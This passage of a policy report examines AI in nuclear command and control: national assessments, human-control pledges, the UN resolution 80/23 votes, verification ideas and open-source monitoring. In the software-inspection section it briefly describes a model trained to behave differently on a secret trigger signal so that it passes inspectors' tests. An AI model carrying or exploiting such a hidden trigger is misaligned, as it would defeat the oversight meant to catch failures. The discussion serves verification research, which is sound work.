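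The five entries may also describe software that plays no part in nuclear decisions, though it could still shape what Russian leaders believe about a crisis. The centre in Moscow manages all of Russia's armed forces and contains a separate control centre for the strategic nuclear forces. In another note, McDonnell and colleagues write that they have "no evidence" that this nuclear control centre uses AI.

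Other assessments differ in purpose, and not all cover both countries. SIPRI published an early country-by-country survey in 2020, and its 2025 report on governance, by Su, Wan and colleagues, deals with risks and possible rules. *Averting AI Armageddon* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), covers China, Russia and the United States for non-specialists. It describes itself as a synthesis of existing analysis, so its agreement with earlier studies is not new evidence for their findings.

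| Assessment | What it documents | What it infers |
|---|---|---|
| SIPRI, 2020 | Public information on AI and nuclear forces, by country | Effects on nuclear risk |
| McDonnell and colleagues, 2023 | Articles, papers and official statements up to 2022 | The probability of each use; possible forces in 2035 |
| CNAS, 2025 | Earlier research, brought together | Which uses are most dangerous |
| SIPRI, 2025 | Ways in which AI could mislead nuclear decision-makers | Which rules might help |
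| Saalman, 2026 | Chinese official and technical writing; nothing on Russian systems | Which Chinese weapons may contain AI |

Saalman's survey needs careful reading because its summary makes stronger claims than its main text. The summary, under a heading about AI in nuclear systems, lists the DF-26 missile, hypersonic glide vehicles and two bombers among the systems in which China "has integrated" functions such as precision guidance and decision-making. The main text lists plausible uses. It says that AI "has the potential to" improve missile guidance, that it "would" help the DF-26 to hit moving ships, and that the bombers "may have some level of AI inclusion".

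The same researchers also appear across several of these reports, and the reports share sources, so three that agree may contain only one piece of evidence. Saalman and Fei Su both helped write SIPRI's 2020 survey, and Fei Su led its 2025 report. CNA relies on Saalman's earlier paper for its rating of Chinese hypersonic weapons, and both CNA and Saalman draw on the 2021 CSET contract study. On Russia, two authors of CNA's 2023 report had worked on its 2021 study, as had Samuel Bendett, who later wrote the report on Russian AI in the same series as CNAS's assessment. This overlap is not improper, since few researchers combine the languages with knowledge of both AI and nuclear weapons.

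### Translation, mirror-imaging and deception

Even a correct translation can mislead. The Chinese word *mubiao* can mean a target to be attacked or an object to be detected, so Probasco and colleagues warn that some requests about space "targets" may concern surveillance rather than attack. They also often could not tell whether "algorithm" meant AI or ordinary orbital mechanics, and they included the doubtful cases.

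The term "early warning" is even more misleading for anyone looking for nuclear AI. In the PLA's requests, it refers to disease outbreaks and to staff who might be a security risk because they use gambling websites. A contract that Saalman lists under decision-making and situational awareness is for an "early warning platform" against cyber attacks. A keyword search would return all of these, although none concerns missiles.

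Translation can also blur technical terms. In Saalman's summary, the Tsinghua scholars advise defenders to "generate adversarial networks". They probably meant generative adversarial networks, models that can produce convincing fake images. That would be a far more specific proposal for fooling an enemy's satellites.

Mirror-imaging is the assumption that another country thinks and organises itself as one's own does. CNA's table has the same rows for all three countries, which makes comparison easy but encourages analysts to look for a Chinese version of every American system, though China may not need one. China has declared that it will never use nuclear weapons first, and for decades it planned to absorb an attack and then retaliate, so saving a few minutes in the warning process mattered less to Beijing than to Washington. This is changing as China builds better warning systems, but China's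 chain of command may still be shorter than the American one. According to a 2024 study that Saalman cites, orders would most likely go straight from the Central Military Commission to the launch units.

The opposite mistake is to overlook something because one's own country would not build it. Until 1991 the United States also had rockets that could broadcast launch orders, but it is not known to have connected them to sensors that checked for nuclear explosions. An American who assumed that the Soviet Union had copied the US system would have missed Perimeter's sensors, its most unusual part.

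Deliberate deception is hardest to rule out in Russia, where much of the evidence comes from a few official statements. Some analysts suspected that the 2015 television broadcast was a deliberate leak, since it let the Kremlin publicise a frightening weapon to the West while appearing embarrassed. That suspicion is a reason to distrust the figures on the page shown in the broadcast, but it hardly affects whether Poseidon exists, for which the submarine is better evidence.

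Faking thousands of Chinese procurement notices would be much harder, because real companies would spend time and money bidding on them. But the PLA could easily plant a few, and a single invented request for AI in a nuclear command post would attract more foreign attention than the other 9,000 notices combined. A striking notice that stands alone therefore needs supporting evidence, such as a contract award, a supplier with the right skills or related research. The PLA could also mislead outsiders by removing revealing notices and leaving routine ones online.

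## Pledges of human control and whether they can be checked

Several nuclear-armed states have promised that people will stay in control of their nuclear weapons, but none has published a full description of the AI in its warning and command systems. A promise is easier to make because it reveals nothing about sensors or software, so outsiders can use it to answer at most one of the four questions about a programme, the one about authority. A government could truthfully make the same promise whether it used no AI or used AI at every step before the launch decision.

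### What governments have promised

The best-known pledge is in the Pentagon's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, which requires a human "in the loop" for any action "critical to informing and executing decisions by the President" to start or stop using nuclear weapons.

In 2021, a national commission on AI recommended that the government restrict AI in decisions to use nuclear weapons. Chris McGuire, who worked on the subject for the commission and then at the White House, told ChinaTalk that when he proposed a statement on this in mid-2021, Defense Department officials found the idea odd and wondered why anyone would let AI make such decisions. He said the sentence got into the review almost because the officials had more pressing concerns. If he is right, the promise probably didn't block anything the Pentagon wanted at the time. That makes the promise easier to believe for 2022, but it has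 yet to face an official who wants a system it would forbid.

France, the United Kingdom and the United States jointly promised to keep "human control and involvement" in every action "critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" about nuclear use. They made the promise in a working paper for the 2022 review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). The UN General Assembly quoted this wording in 2025 but attributed it only to France and the United Kingdom. It also quoted a narrower statement that the United States had made with China. The Assembly did not explain why it left the United States out of the first attribution, and the omission is only weak evidence that the United States had moved away from the broader promise.

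The United States also tried to spread the idea. In February 2023 the State Department published a Political Declaration on the military use of AI, which included a passage on nuclear weapons much like the one in the working paper. The version it opened for other governments to endorse that November left the passage out, and more than 50 governments went on to endorse it. The most likely reason for the deletion is that the State Department wanted many endorsements, and few of the governments it approached had nuclear weapons. The deletion did not withdraw the promise in the Nuclear Posture Review.

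On 16 November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Pranay Vaddi, then a White House arms control official, told ChinaTalk that the United States had worked for a couple of years to get such a statement from China. Vaddi would not call it an agreement. The statement was valuable because both governments put the same sentence in their accounts of the meeting, which is rare because China says so little about nuclear policy.

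American and Chinese accounts of the AI discussions between Presidents Trump and Xi in Shenzhen in November 2026 did not match. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the presidents had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement released after the talks contained that agreement, according to *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (Voice of America, November 2026). ("SI", for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's name for AI.) *The AI arms race has a new front* (Catherine Thorbecke, December 2026) reports that Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without giving details, while China's account called for keeping AI "always under human control".

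Bessent's reported wording covers military decisions, China's covers AI in general, and neither mentions nuclear weapons. "Involved" is also weaker than "control", since an officer who clicks a button to confirm a computer's conclusion is involved. Until the two governments publish a common text, the 2024 sentence is better evidence of what they both accept.

### AI before and after the decision

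AI can affect a nuclear decision without making it. The table compares five hypothetical arrangements with the wording of the 2022 pledges and the sentence from 2024.

| Arrangement | 2022 (US, UK, France) | 2024 (US, China) |
|---|---|---|
| A computer orders a launch by itself | Broken | Broken |
| A model's warning goes straight to the president, and no officer assesses it | Probably broken | Kept |
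| A model merges the sensor data, and an officer confirms the result | Kept | Kept |
| A model recommends one strike option, and the president accepts it | Unclear | Kept |
| The president approves a strike, and autonomous weapons choose the targets | Probably broken | Kept |

The 2022 wording is stricter because it covers "informing and executing" a decision as well as making it. But each government decides which actions are "critical", and human involvement in an action doesn't exclude AI from it. McGuire said people sometimes garble the commitment as "no AI in NC3", which he called "profoundly wrong". He expects AI throughout NC3, with large benefits for early warning, as long as the president makes the decision.

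Vaddi raised the possibility of autonomous weapons in the last row. A president might approve a general option to destroy an enemy's nuclear forces, and autonomous systems already in the region would then attack without separate approval for each target. Vaddi said US nuclear delivery systems have no such autonomy now, but that people might see benefits in it 30 years from now. McGuire thought that once nuclear weapons were flying, AI would probably make many decisions, potentially including some about nuclear use, "but not the initial one". He was predicting what would happen in a war, not interpreting the Nuclear Posture Review, but his prediction is hard to reconcile with a promise of human control that also covers carrying out and ending a strike.

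*AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, a September 2026 article from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, argues that questions about human control are not enough, because AI could influence how leaders detect threats, interpret warnings and judge an enemy's intentions. If leaders rely on its assessments, or need it to keep pace with events it has sped up, it is unclear what meaningful control would be.

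Suppose a warning model raises 20 false alarms a year. If officers have the original satellite and radar data and time to examine it, they might reject 95 per cent of the false alarms, so one a year would reach senior leaders. If they have two minutes and only the model's summary, they might reject 10 per cent, and 18 would get through. These numbers are invented, but in both cases the government could truthfully say that a human had confirmed every warning that reached senior leaders.

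### What the General Assembly asked for

On 1 December 2025 the General Assembly adopted resolution 80/23, its first on AI in nuclear command and control, by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. Mexico was the main sponsor.

The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) "demands" that states maintain human control and oversight over nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems until they have eliminated their nuclear weapons. This is broader than Biden and Xi's statement, which covers only the decision to use a weapon. It also applies to older automation, because it covers NC3 systems "including those that integrate" AI. In the preamble, the Assembly acknowledges that AI could distort what decision-makers see, shorten the time they have and produce "hallucinations" (confident but false output).

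The Assembly asked for little disclosure. It urged nuclear-weapon states to publish policies stating that NC3 systems with AI will remain under human control and will not "autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use, and to "voluntarily inform relevant forums" about how they put this into practice, but only "without prejudice to national security". A government could do all of this without saying whether any of its systems contained AI. The resolution does not provide for an inventory of systems, the release of test results or inspections. General Assembly resolutions of this kind are also not legally binding.

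It is also unclear which states this request covers. In the NPT, "nuclear-weapon States" means only China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. If the Assembly used the term in the same way, it did not ask India, Pakistan, Israel or North Korea to publish anything, though its demand for human control is not limited to nuclear-weapon States.

Some states that voted for the text wanted more from it. According to the transcript of the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025), Egypt regretted that Mexico had given up much of the text's ambition in search of a compromise, only for the nuclear-weapon states to "turn their back". Switzerland thought the text did not address what was specific about human control of nuclear weapons or explain in concrete terms how work should continue.

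The Assembly put the subject on the agenda of its next session, which opened in September 2026, so supporters could propose a successor. On 4 December 2026, the parties to a separate treaty banning nuclear weapons called on all nuclear-armed states to ensure human control of their weapons and warned about AI in command systems. 95.5 WSB's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026), an Associated Press report, counts 75 parties. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the parties' conference.

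### How the nuclear-armed states voted

Resolution 80/23 first went to the Assembly's disarmament committee, the First Committee, which approved it on 31 October 2025 by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions. The United States, the United Kingdom, France and Russia had asked for votes on the text or parts of it, according to *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025), a list kept by the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will. The committee voted separately on a paragraph about the technical limitations of AI and on the decision to return to the subject in 2026.

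| State | AI's limitations | Returning to it in 2026 | Whole text, committee | Whole text, Assembly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France, Israel, Russia, UK, US | Against | Against | Against | Against |
| North Korea | Abstained | Abstained | Against | Against |
| China, India | Abstained | Abstained | Abstained | Abstained |
| Pakistan | In favour | Abstained | Abstained | Abstained |

The committee votes come from the UN General Assembly's *List of proposals contained in the report of the First Committee* (2025), which names every country. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* names the nine opponents in the final vote but not the countries that abstained. A commentary from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, identifies China, India and Pakistan among the countries that abstained.

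France and the United Kingdom voted against the resolution even though it quoted their own promise of human control, so opposing the resolution is not the same as opposing human control. RSIS reports that they and the United States objected that the text did not reflect the benefits AI could have for NC3. Switzerland made a similar criticism but voted in favour, so the objection alone doesn't explain why the three states voted against it. RSIS suggests that the nuclear-armed states wanted to prevent even a non-binding text from creating expectations about their conduct, which fits their votes against discussing the subject again in 2026.

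Russia said it was too early for the General Assembly to discuss the subject because the nuclear-weapon states had not yet discussed it among themselves. China abstained, but its reasons were similar to those of the other nuclear-weapon states, according to RSIS.

Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, reports that the United States opposed a different resolution, on military AI in general, because it feared "a global governance regime" for AI. The Assembly adopted that resolution too. Russia, Israel and North Korea also voted against it, but none of the other nuclear-armed states opposed it or abstained. France and the United Kingdom therefore seem to object more to UN texts on their nuclear command systems than to UN texts on military AI in general.

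The votes are especially useful as evidence about the four states outside the NPT, which have said less about AI and nuclear weapons, though they do not amount to a policy.

Pakistan supported the paragraph on technical limitations, so it has formally endorsed the concern that AI errors could lead to accidental nuclear use. It abstained on the whole text because it thought the resolution overlooked risks outside NC3, as well as differences in how states manage these systems and what they disclose about them. These criticisms don't commit Pakistan to anything in its own forces.

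India explained its vote to the committee, but RSIS does not report the reasons. *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), from the Indian think tank ORF, cites an October 2025 submission in which India called human judgement and oversight essential in military uses of AI. ORF sees little sign that India will automate its NC3 in the short to medium term, because political leaders keep tight control of the weapons. ORF infers this from India's general approach, as the submission is about military AI and is not a pledge about nuclear command.

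Israel voted against the text and both paragraphs. Reaching Critical Will does not list it among the states that explained their votes. Israel has never acknowledged having nuclear weapons, so it could hardly describe how humans control them.

*North Korea* voted against the text but abstained on the two paragraphs, and it isn't on the list of countries that explained their votes either. Its 2022 law on nuclear forces provides for a strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangers its command system. The law does not specify whether officers or a machine would begin that strike. "Automatically" may only mean that officers have standing orders, so neither the law nor the vote shows North Korea's position on AI.

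### Exchanging information

Governments could most easily supplement a pledge by telling each other more. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) reports that UN members and non-governmental organisations held an "informal exchange" on military AI in Geneva on 15–17 June 2026, the first such gathering under UN auspices. Governments could hold similar talks on nuclear command, in public or in confidence.

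In this kind of exchange, an inspector would see only what each government chose to write or say, so a government could hide whole systems. It could also describe its formal procedure accurately but leave out that officers routinely skip a step.

Exchanging statements about human control would be more useful if the statements were specific. No outsider could disprove "humans remain in control". But if a government said that two officers separately compare satellite and radar data before any alert reaches the president, a contract for software that merges the two streams, or a retired officer's memoir, might contradict it. A government that planned to lie would have to consider that risk.

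Governments could also report failures, such as a false alarm caused by a model. Other countries can sometimes see the effects of a false alarm, such as bomber crews suddenly preparing to take off, and could then check whether a report followed. They would see no sign of a false alarm that an officer dismissed within a minute.

Differences between states, which Pakistan has raised, affect how much each can safely disclose. A short description of one command centre reveals little about the American system, which has many, but an enemy of a smaller nuclear power might learn from it exactly what to attack. Identical reporting requirements would therefore be riskier for some states than for others, and some states might agree only to exchange general principles.

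### Agreeing on definitions

The resolution does not define AI, human control or oversight. RSIS defines AI in NC3 as systems trained on large datasets, and excludes those that follow rules written in advance. Under that definition, a ban on letting AI start a nuclear war would not cover a fully automatic version of Perimeter, the Soviet system for ensuring retaliation, because it could launch without a person by following fixed rules. If the aim is to keep humans in charge, a rule covering all automation would be safer than one covering only AI.

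Defining human control is harder. RSIS lists it among the unanswered questions, along with what qualifies as oversight and how anyone could ensure accountability without transparency. One possibility is to describe conditions that a person could check, for example:

- Officers can see the original sensor data as well as the model's conclusion.
- They have a stated minimum time to assess it.
- They can reject the conclusion without a superior's permission.
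- During exercises, instructors regularly feed the model false data, and the officers' record of catching the errors goes into a log.

A definition tells inspectors what to look for, although it doesn't by itself give them anything to inspect. With the list above, an inspector allowed into a training exercise could see which data appeared on the screens and how much time the officers had, but not whether the officers would use that time in a real crisis or whether the government ran a different procedure when no visitor was present.

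Governments can also hide systems through the wording of a pledge. Negotiators know what their own countries have built and may argue for a definition that excludes it. Other delegations might not notice, because they don't know what the system does.

### National fail-safe reviews

A fail-safe review is a comprehensive, independent and periodic check that nuclear weapons and related systems are as safe as possible from accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised use. The United States carried one out in the early 1990s. The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants every nuclear-armed state to hold such reviews and extend them to AI.

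It argues that AI undermines assumptions behind earlier safety reviews, including that systems behave largely as designed and that engineers can test them adequately. Few people are well placed to do the new work, because developers of the most advanced models generally don't understand nuclear operations, and many nuclear operators and policymakers don't understand advanced AI.

Reviewers with the right clearances could see far more than any foreign inspector. They could read the code, examine the training data, compare the model's past warnings with what happened, and interview the crews. If the review extended beyond formal NC3, they could also trace an intelligence report to find out whether anyone had used a language model in writing it. Secret programmes with their own access lists could still be closed to them.

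Another country might learn that a review had taken place and perhaps read a public summary, but it could not tell whether the reviewers were independent or whether anyone had acted on their findings. A government could also announce a review that it never held.

Even so, fail-safe reviews may be the most practical of these measures, because they can work without trust between rivals. A state that finds and fixes a fault in its own warning software is less likely to start a war by mistake, whether or not its enemies believe it has done so. Such reviews also avoid the trade-off that makes inspections difficult, since no foreign visitor learns anything that could help in an attack. They are least promising in countries where nobody can safely tell the leader that the system is flawed.

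Publishing some of the review results would increase trust a little. Without naming any systems, a government might disclose how many of its warning systems use machine learning and how many of the reviewers' recommendations it has carried out. Outsiders would still be unable to check the figures, but they could ask about changes from one review to the next.

### Inspecting the software

According to ORF, non-nuclear states argue that the difficulty of verifying how far AI has entered nuclear systems makes rivals more suspicious of one another. An inspection to settle such suspicions might work as follows:

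1. A government declares which models it uses in a command centre. For each one it hands over a *hash*, a short code calculated from the file, which changes if anybody alters even a small part of the file.
2. Inspectors visit and recalculate the hashes to check that the declared models are the ones installed.
3. They feed test data into the models and record the results.
4. They trace the connections between computers to see where each model's output goes.

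Inspectors can check a hash without reading the model itself, so they learn less that might help an enemy to fool it. But a matching hash shows only that a file is the declared one, not what the model does. The government could also install another file after the visit or run an undeclared model in a different building. Inspectors would also have to trust the computer that calculated the hash, or bring their own and persuade the hosts to connect it to a nuclear command system.

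Inspectors could learn something about a model's behaviour by testing it, but they would need to run a very large number of tests. If a model makes no mistakes in 1,000 representative tests, inspectors can be 95 per cent confident that it fails less than about 0.3 per cent of the time, because a model with that failure rate would have only a 5 per cent chance of passing them all (0.997^1000 ≈ 0.05). A system that assessed its sensor data once a minute would make 525,600 assessments a year, so a failure rate just below 0.3 per cent would still allow nearly 1,600 wrong assessments.

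The tests also assume that the model behaves normally while inspectors are watching. Its developers could have trained it to act differently when it receives a secret signal. If the signal were a string of 64 ones and zeros, inspectors trying random strings would almost certainly never find it, because there are 2^64 (about 18 billion billion) possibilities.

Tracing connections might be more useful for checking the narrowest promise, that a person must start any launch. Without having to understand any AI, inspectors could look at a launch console, see that two people have to turn keys or switches by hand, and check that no cable lets a computer do it for them. But they could vouch only for the consoles they had visited, and a computer might have composed the order that the two people were obeying. To rule that out, inspectors would have to follow the order back to the command centre where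 it began, one of the places a nuclear-armed state would be least willing to let them enter.

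## What open-source monitoring can and cannot establish

Foreign inspectors are unlikely to enter a nuclear command centre soon, so outsiders depend on open-source monitoring, which uses material anyone may lawfully obtain. This has worked well for some nuclear weapons. In the summer of 2021, private researchers found what appeared to be three large fields of missile silos that China had kept secret. Outsiders have had no comparable success with AI in nuclear systems, mainly because software leaves little to photograph.

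### How researchers found China's silos

Decker Eveleth, a former fellow at a nonproliferation research centre in California, found the first silo field near Yumen, in Gansu province in north-western China. *Chinese ICBM Silos* (Lewis and Eveleth, 2021) describes 120 silos under construction across about 700 square miles. A year earlier, the Pentagon had estimated that China had around 100 intercontinental missiles.

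Eveleth recognised the silos by the shelters over them. Analysts had already seen similar shelters at a Chinese missile training area, where builders had left silo parts lying outside. Knowing where to look was harder. A high-resolution satellite image covers about 30 square miles, so covering the Yumen site would take about 23 images, and covering Gansu would take more than 5,000. The company Planet photographs much wider areas almost daily at a resolution of about three metres, which was sharp enough to show the shelters.

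The layout supported the identification. The shelters stood about 3 kilometres apart, and trenches, presumably for cables, connected each possible launch control centre to ten shelters. Some earlier images showed a round pit where a shelter was later built. The researchers first said that construction began after February 2021, but corrected this to March 2020 after checking older images.

Matt Korda of the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) then spotted a second field near Hami. Builders had put domes over at least 14 silos there and cleared ground for 19 more, and the grid suggested an eventual total of about 110, according to FAS's *China Is Building A Second Nuclear Missile Silo Field*. By September, Bugos and Masterson (2021) had counted at least 250 silos at up to three sites (*New Chinese Missile Silo Fields Discovered*). US intelligence agencies may have known already, but the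 public learned of the fields from commercial images, as CNAS's *Commercial satellites — not U.S. intelligence — revealed China’s missile program* (2021) points out. China neither confirmed nor denied that the structures were missile silos, according to FAS's *A Closer Look at China’s Missile Silo Construction*.

Even here, the images did not show how many of the silos would hold missiles. Lewis suspected that China was building more silos than missiles, so that an attacker would have to destroy many empty ones. The United States once planned 4,600 shelters for 200 missiles for the same reason. Eveleth took no position on whether China was doing this.

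### Why software leaves no such trace

Construction at Yumen was visible from space for more than a year, but the replacement of an AI model that helps assess missile warnings would not be. The model is a file, and engineers can replace it as quickly as they can copy a new one, which takes about 13 minutes for a 100-gigabyte file on a network that carries one gigabit a second. On a certified system the paperwork might take months, but it wouldn't appear in satellite images either.

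Sensors don't help much in detecting military AI, because equipment such as an early-warning radar looks the same from outside whether its software follows hand-written rules or uses a learned model. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) contrasts this with the treaty on intermediate-range missiles, under which inspectors measured neutrons to tell a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked identical. Fujimoto and Benz, who work at a US national laboratory, write that AI has no comparable test that could reveal a harmful system in advance.

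The computers that run AI models are easier to see than the models themselves, and analysts have found some of them. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, report that the research group Epoch AI identified the buildings housing 15 per cent of the world's 20.2 million most advanced AI chips. Epoch looked only for large sites, so a broader search would find more. It also traced 15.7 million of the chips to the companies that owned them. Koopmanschap and Barten write that satellites can reliably detect sites only above about 10 megawatts, enough power for roughly 10,000 advanced chips. Smaller sites are harder to distinguish from ordinary buildings.

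A military programme could stay far below that limit. In *One Nuclear Policy Thinker's Approach to AI Use* (2026), the nuclear analyst Ankit Panda describes running open-weight language models, whose files anyone can download, on a gaming computer at home. If such a computer draws half a kilowatt, it uses one twenty-thousandth of 10 megawatts. Software that looked for missile launchers in satellite images might need one such machine or many.

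Finding a data centre also reveals little about its purpose. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), satellites are unlikely to distinguish AI data centres from others and may confuse both with other industrial buildings. Even a confirmed AI data centre could be used to translate intercepted messages and search for missile launchers on the same day.

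Recent construction at Pine Gap, a US satellite surveillance base in central Australia, illustrates the problem. *Pine Gap War-Fighting Base's Expanding Use of AI* (Doyle, 2026) combines satellite images with job notices. The images show a new five-hectare compound, begun between October 2025 and April 2026, with what appear to be twelve circular concrete pads. In October 2026 the contractor Leidos advertised for a data-centre engineer in nearby Alice Springs, and another contractor, SAIC, sought an engineer familiar with chilled water plants. Both jobs required US citizenship and a top-secret clearance.

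Doyle reasonably concludes that the base is expanding its data-centre capacity. Whether the expansion is for AI is less clear, because the text Doyle quotes from the Leidos and SAIC advertisements doesn't mention AI. A link to nuclear weapons is even less certain. Doyle cites an earlier report by Peter Cronau that a previous expansion was mainly meant to help find and target Chinese missile silos, but that report concerned different buildings. Richard Tanter, who has studied the base for years, thinks more data-centre capacity is inevitable but said it was too early to know from open sources what the new construction was for.

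### What each kind of source has revealed

Outsiders almost never learn how well a military AI system works. An exception came in September 2026, when CNN reported a near miss from that spring, during the war with Iran. According to nuclear-news' repost of the CNN article, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (2026), an analyst at a special operations command had circulated a report that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The military prepared to intercept the ship, and two sources said armed personnel were getting ready to board. Just before the operation, officials found that the analyst had used a chatbot, which had misidentified the cargo.

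The chatbot had no connection with NC3, but it could have helped start a confrontation between two nuclear-armed states. We know about it only because people spoke to reporters.

The table compares what different sources have revealed, using examples from the cases described so far.

| Source | Does it exist? | What does it do? | What authority does it have? | How well does it work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
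| Budgets | Hoover: $74.5 million planned for 2019 | Applies machine learning to sensors; target not named | – | – |
| Contracts and solicitations | The Air Force wants a tool for Minuteman III | Organises maintenance data | – | Unclear whether anyone even delivered the PLA's robot dogs |
| Papers and patents | Research linked to a Chinese Rocket Force university | Adapts image models to new satellite data | – | No evidence of use in service |
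| Job notices | Data-centre staff for Pine Gap | Storage, networks and cooling; purpose unknown | – | – |
| Testimony and speeches | STRATCOM tools in development | Help leaders decide | "Human-led" | No measurements |
| Company announcements | OpenAI's o3 on the Venado supercomputer | Studies plutonium ageing, among other tasks | Anthropic's limits on the use of Claude | No error rates |
| Leaks and former insiders | The missile-finding prototype of 2018 | Tracks mobile launchers | Officers make the final decision in Perimeter | One known failure: the ship's cargo |
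| Satellite images | New compound at Pine Gap | Unknown | – | – |

Most of what outsiders know about authority comes from officials, companies and former insiders, and they have to take much of it on trust. The table's only evidence on performance is one failure. Leaks probably tend to be about failures, since people have a stronger reason to talk to a reporter about a near disaster than about a system that works. A list of leaked failures therefore wouldn't give a fair estimate of how often military AI goes wrong.

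The sources are more useful together. For example, the officials' account of the $83 million programme would have been easier to dismiss without the budget line.

### A study of Pentagon grant solicitations

Reading thousands of routine documents is more systematic than waiting for a leak. *Basic Research, Lethal Effects* (Widder, Gururaja and Suchman, 2024) applies this approach to Pentagon grant solicitations from late 2007 to late 2023, which invite researchers to propose projects for funding.

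The researchers began with 46,175 solicitations from grants.gov, the US government's public grants website. They kept the 9,292 from the Defense Department, then dropped everything that wasn't a PDF, which left 7,187 documents. Most of the discarded files contained budgets, worksheets or templates, though the researchers acknowledge that some Word files had relevant content.

They used three tools to decide what to read closely:

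- A searchable database let them look for keywords and filter the results by date and agency. Searching for "AI" in documents from DARPA returned 101 results, issued between March 2010 and June 2023.
- A clustering program grouped solicitations with almost identical titles. It counted how many characters one would have to change to turn one title into another. Titles that differ only in the year are very close, so the program could pick out funding schemes that the Pentagon renews regularly.
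- A topic model sorted passages into 40 themes according to which words tended to appear together. The researchers chose the number 40 themselves, and they describe the results as a matter of trained judgement.

The tools helped locate documents, but the findings come from reading them. One is a recurring argument, called "one small problem", in which a solicitation praises a method, mentions a limitation that matters in war, and offers money to fix it. Another is that calls for "basic research", which is supposed to have no specific application, often steered applicants towards military uses.

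The documents also show a change in attitudes to deep learning, the kind of machine learning behind most current AI. Some solicitations from 2017 and 2018 referred to its "crippling fragility", and several instructed applicants not to use it. By 2021, one included a prediction that autonomous systems would carry out many cyber tasks within ten years, although it also said that deep learning came with few guarantees about behaviour. Comparing solicitations over time can reveal such a shift, which is hard to see in a single speech or strategy.

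Widder and colleagues describe no solicitation for AI in nuclear warning or command, but this is weak evidence that no such work exists, because their collection would be unlikely to include it. Agencies don't post classified requests on a public website, and they are unlikely to buy software for a warning centre through a university grant. The researchers also kept only Defense Department documents, which excluded anything from the Energy Department and its weapons laboratories. Basic and applied research together made up less than 10 per cent of the Pentagon's research and development spending in 2022, so most of the money went to other kinds of work.

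Widder and colleagues didn't design their study to measure how common a subject was. They call their analysis indicative rather than comprehensive, and they cite about 35 of the 7,187 documents. They are open critics of military research funding, and someone with other views might have picked different examples. A solicitation shows what an agency hoped to fund, and the researchers suggest comparing their findings with records of the contracts and grants it awarded.

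The database may be the most useful part for monitoring nuclear AI. Anyone who rebuilt it could add the Energy Department's solicitations and search for terms such as "missile warning" or "mobile launcher". They might still find nothing, but they would know which documents they had searched.

### How wording defeats a search

Keyword searches work only if officials use the expected words, and the results partly reflect which terms are in fashion. In the grant solicitations, the fashionable vocabulary moved from control theory in the late 2000s to big data and network science around 2012, and then to AI. In successive versions of one 2013 call for social science research, "belief formation" became "belief propagation", the name of a popular algorithm.

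Keyword counts can also distort budget totals. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) gives a Bloomberg Government count of 305 unclassified Pentagon research programmes that mentioned AI or machine learning, with a combined request of $5.0 billion for fiscal 2021. Widder and colleagues cite a Pentagon request of $1.8 billion for AI research, development and testing in fiscal 2024. The two figures probably differ because they count different things, not because spending fell by almost two-thirds in three years. A keyword count can include the whole budget of a programme in which AI plays a small part.

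The problem became worse on 29 September 2026, when President Trump signed an order to replace the term "artificial intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that federal agencies must now write "Super Intelligence", or SI, in their letters, websites, reports and policy documents. The order uses the existing legal definition of artificial intelligence for the new term, so it covers the same technology.

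If an agency publishes 100 notices a year about AI, and after the order 60 of them use only the new term, a search for "AI" or "artificial intelligence" would show a 60 per cent fall even though the agency was doing as much as before. Adding "SI" to the search would recover the missing notices but also bring in irrelevant ones, because the abbreviation also stands for the international system of units and, on classified US documents, for "special intelligence" from intercepted communications.

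Agencies haven't applied the change evenly. Giella found an Energy Department announcement of awards to advance "Super Intelligence" that listed 12 projects, half of which still had "AI" in their names. Congress may keep the old term, as Representative Ted Lieu has predicted. If so, an agency's budget request and the hearing about it could use different words for the same programme.

Analysts can also read too much into the new words. Technology companies use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical AI that far exceeds human abilities. In a Pentagon request for "Super Intelligence" to manage missile spares, the term would more likely mean an ordinary AI model.

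On 13 November 2026 the Pentagon's AI office, the CDAO, became the Super Intelligence Office, according to Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026), and its website moved to a new address. Vincent's *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (2026) reports that the redesigned site names only two officials and no longer shows basic details of the office's priorities and structure. Pentagon spokespeople would not confirm who runs Maven Smart System, the military's main AI platform for command and intelligence, which grew out of Project Maven.

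Searching for what a system does, rather than for "AI", partly avoids the problem of changing vocabulary. Terms such as "sensor fusion", "trajectory prediction" and "attack assessment" change less with fashion, though searches for them also find systems with no machine learning. Programme names, contract numbers and suppliers can help connect documents from before and after a change of vocabulary. Saving copies of web pages also helps, because the pages may later disappear.

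### Common errors

According to the announcement of the office's new name, existing programmes would continue, but someone who compared the old and new versions of its website might conclude that the Pentagon had abandoned Project Grant and the other priorities. An office's failure to mention a programme is weak evidence that the programme does not exist if the office would probably not have mentioned it either way, as the earlier calculation about priority lists showed.

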